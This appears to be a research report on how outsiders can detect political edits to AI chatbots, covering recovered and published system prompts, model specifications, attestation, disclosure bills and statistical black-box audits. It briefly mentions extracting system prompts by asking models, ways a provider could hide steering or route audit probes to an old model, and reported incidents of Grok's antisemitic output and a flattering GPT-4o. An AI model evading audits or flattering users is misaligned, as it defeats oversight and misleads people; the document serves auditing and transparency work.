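Where a company has published a prompt, researchers can compare a recovered copy with the official one. *Just Ask* (2026) reports a score of 0.89 for similarity of meaning between its recovered prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast and xAI's published text. This score is good evidence that recovery can yield real content, but it doesn't show whether any single line was recovered correctly. A copy of a hundred-line prompt could omit the one line an investigator needs, such as an instruction to ignore certain sources, and still be very similar to the original.

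People who circulate leaked prompts sometimes edit them. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, relays a message from Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who had cleaned up his copy of a Claude prompt to make it more "human-readable". Differences between two such copies can therefore come from the collector rather than the company.

### What the developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their leading models. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) added Mistral, a French company, and got the same result.

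| Developer | November 2025 | 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Versions used with web search; instructions for tools and features; Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Published | Old files still public | Apparently everything since late 2025 |
| OpenAI | Not published | Not published | ChatGPT's prompts; hidden text in the API |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Not published | Not published | All chat prompts |
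| Mistral | Not assessed | Not published | All chat prompts |

xAI's place beside Anthropic is now doubtful. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update of its repository to December 2025. In September 2026, GitHub's listing for xAI gave an even earlier date, November 18, 2025, although the company had updated several of its other repositories that month and the month before. Both dates fall before the release of Grok 4.20 in February 2026 and long before Convovo tested Grok 4.7. Willison already described Anthropic in April as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

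Anthropic's disclosure also has gaps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. This is a serious omission for anyone studying political answers, because questions about current politics often need a search, and an instruction about which sources to trust would have the most effect when the model searches.

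The published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and the rules for particular features. In the diff for Fable 5.1, Willison noticed that Anthropic had removed the guidelines for ending abusive conversations. But when he asked Claude about them, it described detailed rules and said they came from separate blocks of text that follow the core prompt. Someone who read only the diff would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the rules. For an earlier model, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) used leaked text to fill in the missing tool instructions.

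API requests may also include text the customer didn't write. xAI's repository includes the text it adds before some API requests, but Willison found no official documentation of GPT-5's hidden text. For coding tools, the companies' practices are almost reversed. The instructions for OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe are public, but Anthropic doesn't publish those for Claude Code. One of the Codex instructions bars GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins or raccoons unless they are relevant. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) noted that, among developers of downloadable models, neither Meta nor DeepSeek disclosed the prompt on its own service.

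The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may still not see the prompt. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, urges companies to publish their system prompts and governments to consider requiring it. It argues that a mandate in any large market would force companies to be open everywhere. That would be true if a company used the same prompt worldwide, but a company could write a separate prompt for the market with the mandate.

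### When the published prompt isn't the one in use

Within two months of xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompts, the public files proved incomplete. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison first suspected that they were caused by two lines in the public prompts, which Quiroz-Gutierrez had reported. xAI instead blamed other instructions, and Willison found that one of them, which began "You tell it like it is", appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

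The repository can't show whether xAI's account is right, because the company updated it by hand and a line missing from it could still have been running. Willison urged xAI to make the repository update automatically when a new prompt goes live. Engadget reports that xAI published the new prompt afterwards. But Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of August 20, 2025 described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt, even though the company had blamed such a change in May.

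Even an up-to-date file can be incomplete. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, documents with blanks that software fills in when the chatbot runs. Claude's prompt has a harmless blank for the current date and time, but a blank could also hold a paragraph about an election, and inserting it would not change the public template.

Text can also enter from outside the company's own template. Zhang et al. (2026), in *AEX*, describe software that sits between a customer and a model and can rewrite prompts, add policy instructions or remove parts of the answer. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns that a provider could show regulators acceptable wording while shaping answers through fine-tuning or code hidden in the prompt. This is a possibility rather than a documented case, but it means that a public prompt with no sign of steering is weak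 evidence that the system isn't steered.

### Proving a match

Chan suggests that developers could use hardware-signed attestation to prove that the published prompt is the one in use. Some processors have a protected area and can prove what software and data it holds. The processor computes a hash of the contents, which is a short string that changes completely if one letter of the input changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the rest of the machine can't read.

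An outsider would compute the hash of the published prompt, check the signature and compare the two hashes. If they matched, the prompt in the protected area would be identical to the published one. If such a system had been in place in July 2025, the return of Grok's discarded instructions would have changed the hash, provided that the protected area included the code that brought them back. When a prompt is built from a template, its hash changes whenever the date or other inserted text changes. The hash would therefore have to cover the template and the program that fills it in, and outsiders would need to read that program to know what it could insert.

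Attestation doesn't automatically prove that users' questions reach the attested system. *Trust, but verify* (2025) argues that even if a processor proves that it holds a particular model, the server may use another to answer requests. Similarly, a company could show inspectors a machine with an approved prompt and send the public to one with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues' proposal, AEX, addresses part of the problem by attaching a signed record to each request and its output. The record would distinguish rewriting that the customer had accepted from unauthorised changes. But a signature proves only who vouches for the record, so someone still has to trust the signer.

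Chan notes that attestation might slow a model down. Another approach, a zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its contents, but *Trust, but verify* cites 13 minutes to prove a single run of a small model. A proof about the prompt also wouldn't cover filters, search results or routing unless the developer brought those inside the protected area too.

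### What a prompt can't show

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its prompt, or move a behaviour from the prompt into the weights. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that Anthropic had removed several quick fixes from its prompt when it released Claude 4, including help with trick questions such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". Claude 4 got the strawberry question right without the help, presumably because its training had made the fix unnecessary. In the same way, a developer could tell a model to assume that the media are biased, train the next version to do so unprompted, and then delete the instruction. To someone comparing the two prompts, the developer would appear to have stopped steering the model, even though the new version still assumed the media were biased.

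Comparing versions of a system prompt can't reveal changes to the underlying model. The Decoder reported that xAI promised a fix to Grok 4's model to stop it relying on Musk's opinions, and that change wouldn't appear in the prompt. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, doubted that the prompt could explain Grok's praise of Hitler, because he thought a small prompt edit couldn't push other companies' models that far. An attested hash of the weights would show that a developer had changed them, but not how the change affected the answers.

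## Do published specifications of model behaviour make edits visible?

A system prompt is only one influence on a chatbot's answers. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how their models should behave, whether or not the behaviour comes from the system prompt. If each version is dated, someone who gets a surprising answer can look up the rule in force that day. They may find that the model broke the rule, that it followed the rule, or that the developer has changed the rule since people last asked.

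The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes the example request "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI wants the model to make the case for taxes, and gives "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as an example of a reply that would violate the rule.

Suppose a ChatGPT user sends this request in November 2025 and gets that polite refusal. The model has broken the rule, and the user can report a bug. Another user gets an essay praising taxes and posts it, without the request, as proof of left-wing bias. The model has followed the rule, so anyone who objects to the essay is objecting to the rule. The same essay would have been a failure if the user had only asked "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", because OpenAI wants the model to present both sides in reply to that question.

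A third user remembers making the request in mid-2024 and getting a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version, from May 2024. Users could already override the defaults, so that version didn't clearly require a refusal, but a refusal did match that default's heading. By October 2025 OpenAI was treating almost the same reply as a mistake.

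Dated versions of a specification show that a rule has changed, but not whether the change was a correction. Still, if OpenAI had dropped the 2024 default a week after a finance minister complained about it, readers could use those versions to disprove any claim by the company that the new rule had always been there.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec one of five levels of authority. It also gives levels to instructions from users and from API customers, whom it calls developers.

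| Level | Who can override it | Example from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Apply the same standards to similar cases |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | OpenAI or the API customer | A business's instructions to its own chatbot |
| User | Also users, if they do so explicitly | Present contested subjects objectively |
| Guideline | The same people, even by implication | Never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive |

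Objectivity is a user-level rule, so a business that builds on OpenAI's API may switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells its chatbot to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct reply begins with "No". A slanted answer from another company's app is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI has changed anything.

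OpenAI makes a stronger commitment for its own products, such as ChatGPT, promising never to use system messages in them "to intentionally compromise objectivity" or related principles. Under the October 2025 text, customising or localising these products also must not override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law.

Outsiders can't check the promise directly, because OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts. The October text also doesn't protect the rule against avoiding sensitive subjects from being overridden, because that rule is only a guideline, although a separate rule counts refusing to discuss controversial topics as a form of steering. The exception for legal compliance means a government could get a different version of ChatGPT by passing a law, but OpenAI commits to being open about significant adaptations to local laws, especially where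 they could affect fundamental human rights.

A government might also have influence through OpenAI's three stated goals, one of which is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue these goals on their own, but it does want people to consult the goals when a rule is ambiguous. An official who threatens the company over an ambiguous case therefore gives it a reason, within its own framework, to choose the official's preferred reading.

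OpenAI has kept the text of the Model Spec in a public repository since February 2025, and it announces revisions in its release notes. The notes list updates in September, October and December 2025 and on August 18, 2026. Many of the changes concerned teenagers, mental health and software agents. But the August update clarified how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises", which could affect its answer to a question such as "How did fraud decide the 2020 election?" The notes describe that change in a single clause, so a reader has to compare the old and new texts to see what is different.

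Even the full public text doesn't include everything OpenAI tells its models. The company says this version may leave out some details, and it has more detailed policies that can also set rules. It also says the public text is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec for models it hasn't finished, usually aiming zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. A model that breaks a new rule may therefore simply be older than the rule, though a company could use that excuse for a long time. OpenAI also says that when training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, it changes either the behaviour or the document. If it changes the document, the behaviour no longer breaks the rules, and readers need the old version to see that it ever did.

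### How often OpenAI's models follow the rules

In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, divided the document into 225 substantive clauses and used models such as GPT-5 to help write 596 short conversations that test them. At least one researcher checked each conversation, and each comes with a short note on what would count as following the clause it tests.

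GPT-5 Thinking grades the tested model's answer, reading it alongside the Model Spec and the note. It gives five scores from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant 84%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

The model with the best score also did the grading. Guo and Wolfe checked the notes against human labels, but a model may still prefer answers that resemble its own. A grader from another company would help rule this out. They also caution that older models lose some points because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules.

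The test is too coarse to reveal a narrow edit. It has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so an edit that reversed every answer about one clause would move the overall score by about half a percentage point. If we treat the 596 conversations as a random sample, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the two-point gap between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking might be due to chance. The conversations are also simple and everyday, without trick questions. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view" and recommend comparing models section by section instead of relying on the totals.

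Compliance also matters less where people dispute the rule. In a separate study of public opinion, OpenAI found that people agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings of answers under the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A perfect compliance score would not reassure people who think OpenAI's rules on politics are slanted.

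### Principle or politics in February 2025?

On February 12, 2025, OpenAI rewrote its rules on contested subjects and put them in a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the model should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective. The announcement also says users should be able to discuss any idea with the model unless doing so would seriously harm someone.

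OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle, which it called intellectual freedom. It cited outside feedback on the first version and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules, though it admitted that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views. The earlier text gives this account some support, because "Assume an objective point of view" was already a default in May 2024, six months before the presidential election. The rules also don't name a side for the model to favour. In the October 2025 version, the same section requires the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, to write an argument, when asked, that Stalin was a good leader, and to criticise OpenAI for keeping its models closed.

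Others saw an attempt to please the new government. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his allies had long accused chatbots of left-wing bias. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, suspected the company of trying to impress the administration, though he had not yet read the whole document. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objected to the content, arguing that the model answer to "Don't all lives matter?" tried to find a middle position. OpenAI again defended objectivity as the default in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), eight days before Trump signed his order against "woke AI".

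These readings are compatible, since a company can believe in a principle and also choose a convenient time to announce it. The public versions at least let people separate the old parts from the new. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long independent commentary, compares the new text with the first version. The objectivity rule predates the administration, so it meets the test of being a standard set in advance. The willingness to argue from any perspective has no obvious equivalent among the 2024 defaults, so it was a new choice of values.

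Better evidence would come from the models' answers. If OpenAI was following the principle, its models should have become more willing to discuss both subjects awkward for the left and subjects awkward for the right. If it was accommodating Trump, they might have become more willing to discuss only one of the two. Researchers can use the Model Spec to decide which answers to collect, but they still need answers from before and after the change.

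### Anthropic's constitution and the companies that publish nothing

Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. It published the first version in May 2023 and a new one on January 21, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The old version was a fairly simple list of rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new one as an attempt to teach Claude how to think. Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations.

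*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution directly in training, to generate synthetic examples and rank Claude's responses. A revision can therefore change how later models behave, as well as record what Anthropic wants from them, but it can't alter the weights of models already released. OpenAI, by contrast, says it writes the Model Spec mainly for people, and describes it as an interface rather than an implementation.

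The move from rules to principles makes edits harder to trace. If a developer changes one rule in a list, a reader can find the changed line and write a question to test it. But if the developer replaces the list with a long explanation of its reasoning, almost every line is new, and readers can't easily tell from comparing the two texts which answers should change. Principles also leave more room for disagreement about whether an answer broke them. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that two readers would usually agree whether an answer follows them.

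The constitution is open about Anthropic's own interests. Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads it as generally putting those interests ahead of the interests of users and of the businesses that deploy Claude. He credits Anthropic for publishing something that might embarrass it, but argues that it could have been more transparent. Such a ranking need not mean that Claude should slant its answers in the company's favour, but an outsider who found such a slant would have to look for a more specific rule before calling it a failure.

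No other developer had published a specification when Chan surveyed the field in 2026. Google DeepMind once published rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, but it is unclear whether they apply to the company's current models. xAI has published system prompts and a slogan about seeking the truth, which are not enough to classify a surprising answer as the tax example requires.

A company that publishes no specification may still have one. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* recounts how a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page internal Meta document in August 2025. The document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta deleted those passages after journalists asked about them. Nearly everyone would call the removal a correction, but without the leak nobody outside Meta would have known about the rule or the edit.

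### Evidence that a model follows its specification

A developer can revise its specification without changing the model. Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, is especially worried about this because a company could do it in response to public criticism. People might then trust a model that doesn't follow its rules, or avoid one that does. Chan therefore wants developers to publish their rules along with evidence that their models follow them.

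As part of this evidence, the developer would report a test result before release for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why it has none. It would keep reporting after release, when millions of people use the model in ways the tests did not cover. It would also keep a public list of serious violations and explain how it investigated and fixed each one. OpenAI's evaluations provide some of this evidence. Its post-mortems on the flattering version of GPT-4o resemble the incident reports Chan has in mind, but they are separate documents rather than entries in a regular record.

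The rest would concern the company's own procedures. A developer might name an employee responsible for adherence, say when staff may report serious violations to outsiders, or explain how it audits training data for secret loyalties. If it announced a procedure and then dropped it without a good reason, outsiders could take that as a sign of weak effort. For studying political edits, the most useful item would be a description of what the company does to reduce political bias, since outsiders could then see whether it looks for bias in both directions.

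Chan acknowledges that a developer that had secretly trained its model to favour an owner or a government would probably not write this into a public specification, so the model could follow every published rule and still favour them. Suppose a chatbot gives balanced answers on taxes, abortion and immigration but plays down one investor's legal troubles. It might score 98% on tests of the published rules, and a reader would have no reason to suspect anything.

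Pressure to prove adherence could also make specifications worse. A company that expects to publish its scores has a reason to remove difficult rules or make them vague. A model can visibly fail to "present the strongest arguments on each side", whereas almost any answer satisfies "be thoughtful about politics". Chan replies that developers may still work on the difficult behaviours privately and announce them once they succeed. Even if they do, outsiders would lack a standard set in advance for judging edits made in the meantime.

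The scores would be hard to interpret. It isn't obvious what a 95% adherence rate means or whether the difference between 95% and 98% matters, and two companies may test rules with the same name differently. Outsiders may also be unable to verify the scores. Chan doesn't claim to have solved these problems.

### Rules that would require disclosure

Under Measure 7.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chan describes it, companies that have signed the code's safety and security chapter must already submit specifications of model behaviour to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document adherence where a behaviour bears on a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation. That duty probably doesn't extend to behaviour outside the listed risks, so it might not cover a mild political slant. The submissions go to officials, as do the code's reports on system prompts and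 American vendors' paperwork, so the public gets no dated versions to compare.

US Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the bipartisan *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) on March 26, 2026. It would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules for developers of large models, including any whose model has more than 10 million monthly users. The rules would require these developers to disclose each model's version, release date and knowledge cutoff, and "an overview of past edits to such model". Fully open-source models would be exempt.

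That phrase about past edits is the closest any of these proposals comes to a public change log, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. The bill describes a foundation model by its training, size and general usefulness, so a change to a system prompt might not count as an edit to the model. On that reading, the overview would leave out the prompt edits xAI made to Grok in July 2025. The bill also doesn't require a company to say why it made an edit or who asked for it.

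The bill also would not require companies to write a specification. A company would have to describe its efforts to align its model with a federal risk framework, a similar federally approved standard or a model specification, so it could choose the framework instead. Companies could redact material to protect national security if they marked and briefly justified each redaction. If a security agency had asked for an edit, the public might learn only that the company had withheld something.

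The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Beyer introduced it, and LegiScan (2026), a service that tracks legislation, showed no further action as of late August. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports support from consumer-facing groups, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America. The industry group TechNet favours federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, suggested that companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules while critics accuse it of politicisation. That concern is stronger for answers on politics than on most other subjects, because the FTC has also proposed to police ideological distortion. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill would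 mainly create new grounds for lawsuits.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, counts such lawsuits as a benefit. In its view, published rules and test results would help courts decide whether a company had been negligent and help customers leave a product whose values they dislike. The institute recommends that Congress require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering a model's intended values, its policies on different kinds of content, and "post-training modifications that shape outputs and system values". The last item would cover edits that a published system prompt can't reveal. The institute also asks for test results on ideological neutrality and for legal protection for whistleblowers.

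The institute mainly complains about left-wing bias, but its remedy would apply equally to an owner who pushed a model to the right. It says that the government should not dictate where companies "set the ideological dial", only that the public should know the setting. Some of its evidence is thin. To support its claim that executives deliberately bias their models, it cites an April 2025 exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should bias ChatGPT toward better policies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The reply may have been a joke, and the institute identifies no edit that followed. Such an edit would have broken the rule against steering users that OpenAI had published two months earlier.

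The three campaign groups' free-speech argument about system prompts is also relevant to specifications. OpenAI and Anthropic could hand over documents they have already written, but a company without a specification would have to write down its values on the government's orders. A court might regard that as compelled speech even if the company were free to choose the values.

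## How can an outsider show that a model's answers have changed?

Outsiders can use published prompts and rules to decide what to ask a model, but only its answers can show whether its behaviour changed. The usual evidence is two screenshots, one from before a suspected edit and one from after. This is weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a model refuses a question about an election 30% of the time, two screenshots taken a minute apart will show one refusal and one answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even with no change to the model.

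An auditor has to show a behavioural difference, meaning a systematic difference in how two versions of a model answer the same inputs. Outsiders usually have to use a black-box audit, a test based only on a system's inputs and outputs.

### Noise and baselines

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If the model gives word i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of that word at temperature T is

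P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two candidate words score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the top-scoring word, but answers can still vary. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored hosted models every hour, explain that a company's servers process many users' requests together on different machines, which slightly alters the scores. When two words have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is picked.

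In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured this noise in ordinary chat apps. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. When Vasilyev repeated the same prompt immediately, the scores changed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral. Gemini gave the same action opposite signs almost 4% of the time. Scores differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points from one day to the next, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. An outsider who reorders a questionnaire could therefore mistake the effect for a small change in the model.

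An auditor needs many answers to each question from both before and after the change, collected with the same wording, order and settings. Collecting two batches before the change also helps, because the difference between them shows how much the model's answers vary without it. A fixed version name in an API suggests that the weights will stay the same between batches, but it doesn't guarantee this, and users can't easily check. Chat apps can switch models without notice.

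*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, with a saved baseline from Grok 3, which nobody can query anymore. The researcher had collected the baseline in February, using the same conversations, before planning the main study.

### A permutation test by hand

After collecting two batches of answers, the auditor has to decide whether the batches differ by more than chance. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test that other researchers designed to detect copied system prompts.

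1. Choose several questions on a subject and collect the same number of answers to each, before and after the suspected change.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A separate model does this, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings in each batch and calculate how similar the two averages are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and lower the further apart they point.
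4. For each question, mix the old and new answers, deal them at random into two new batches, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the random batches were at least as dissimilar as the real ones. That share is the p-value. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, conclude that the answers changed.

If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" mean nothing, and shuffling them should make no difference.

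Suppose an auditor asks a model whether Crimea is part of Russia, posing the question three times before an update and three times after. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each answer's embedding has only two, one for emphasis on Russian control and one for emphasis on international law.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Sum |
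|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | (1, 5) | (4, 14) |
| After | (4, 1) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (14, 4) |

The sums point the same way as the averages, so they give the same cosine:

(4 × 14 + 14 × 4) / (4² + 14²) = 112/212 ≈ 0.53

There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two labelled batches of three. Two of them, the real arrangement and the same one with the labels swapped, give 0.53. The other 18 mix old answers with new ones and give 0.90 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

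Three answers per batch are too few for the test to reach the 5% limit, even though the answers could hardly have changed more. With four per batch there are 70 arrangements, and an equally clean split gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%. Two screenshots allow only two arrangements, and both show the same difference between batches, so the p-value is always 100%.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by editing system prompts themselves. For religion, they added a line such as one telling the model it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible, then asked five questions about faith and public life. For politics, they told the model it was part of a community that had researched a conspiracy theory, and that it should let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered general subjects such as inequality and schools and didn't mention the theory. In both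 experiments, they gave some pairs of batches the same prompt to measure false alarms.

| Edit to the prompt | Model | Edits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
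| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian values | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The Grok 4 experiment is the most realistic, because it started from the long prompt that xAI published. But Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version, so the 37 detections are all of the same edit. That edit was also heavy-handed, adding conservative or religious values in several places. They didn't test retraining, changed search results or any other kind of intervention.

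The experiment's "neutral" Grok prompt included xAI's disputed lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, but it shows that the test uses the model's earliest recorded behavior as its baseline, even if that behavior was already skewed. If an auditor starts after a model has been steered, the test will flag a later correction but not the original steering.

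The test is also very sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference, though such errors are unlikely to alter a model's stance. A low p-value means the two batches probably came from different systems, but someone has to read or score the answers to find out whether the difference matters.

### Allowing for small changes

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the auditor decide in advance how much change to ignore. Their test starts from a score between 0 and 1 for each answer, such as how toxic it is. An imaginary gambler with $1 then bets, prompt by prompt, that the old and new models' scores differ. A small neural network places the bets, using what it has learned from earlier prompts. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth W becomes

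W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the two models' scores, φ is the network's betting rule, and ε is the tolerance.

If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to profit from any bet. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

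Suppose the models differ and the gambler's wealth grows by 3% per prompt when the tolerance is zero. It passes $20 after about 100 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0072 slows the growth, so reaching $20 takes about 134 prompts. A tolerance of 0.03 cancels the gains, so the test does not flag the change.

A tolerance of 0.0072 is hard to interpret in practice, so Richter and colleagues set tolerances by comparison with familiar changes. For a strict check of toxicity, they used 0.0038, the distance between the model Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. They chose 0.0072 because adding worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's translations by that amount. A more lenient tolerance, 0.076, was the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less.

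In the strict check, the test used up to 4,000 answers and detected all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks. In the translation check, it distinguished Llama 3 from Aya, a better translator, after 100 answers in nearly every run. With the tolerance set to zero, it detected almost 80% of the least altered models in a set whose safety training the researchers had removed, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

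That study did not test political answers, and an auditor who wanted to would need a reliable way to score slant. The test can also miss a very isolated change, such as an edit that protects one politician, because it compares scores across the whole set of prompts. A developer could also exploit the tolerance by making ten small changes that each stay within it. To catch this, an auditor should keep comparing new answers with the original baseline as well as with last month's answers.

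### Checking whether a host still serves the same model

Some tests can detect a new model without using political questions. Chauvin and colleagues monitor models hourly by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over repeated requests, then use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. Retraining usually changes all the weights slightly, so the probabilities after "x" shift even if the retraining was about something else.

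In laboratory tests, this method detected a single step of additional training on one example. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods the researchers tried. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, reveal the probabilities this method requires.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need them. They send a model many very short prompts at the lowest temperature, three times each, and keep the prompts that produce more than one reply. For these prompts, the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the near-tie, and the model then gives the same reply every time.

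The auditor starts with five prompts, each of which the model answers with one of two equally likely replies, and later sends each prompt three more times. If nothing has changed, the chance that all three replies to a given prompt agree is 1 in 4, and the chance of this happening for all five prompts is 1 in 1,024. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

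These tests also react to new hardware, so they are best used as a cheap way for an auditor to decide when to run a full set of political questions. A company could recognise the unusual requests and keep sending them to the old model, though it would risk embarrassment if someone found out. Detecting no change is also weak evidence that political answers are unchanged, because a new filter for questions about an election, or a new search index, needn't affect the reply to a test prompt such as "x".

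### What the long-running monitors have found

Three other projects have asked models the same social or political questions over long periods. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed models through a presidential campaign. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public monitor of refusals. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' answers moved politically left or right.

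| Monitor | What it asks | Schedule | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | 573 election questions, each in 22 variations | Almost daily, July–November 2024 | 12 models |
| AI Watchman | To repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics | Every two weeks, from mid-2025 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek |
| *Changing Tunes* | 200 questions on 12 political topics | Weekly for 36 weeks | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
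| Vasilyev | To score 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms | Twice daily, September 13–October 12, 2026 | Five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral |

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but affected many questions at once. To distinguish changes in the models from the effects of news, the researchers included questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the state of the race. For example, a new opinion poll is unlikely to change how a model explains the Electoral College overnight.

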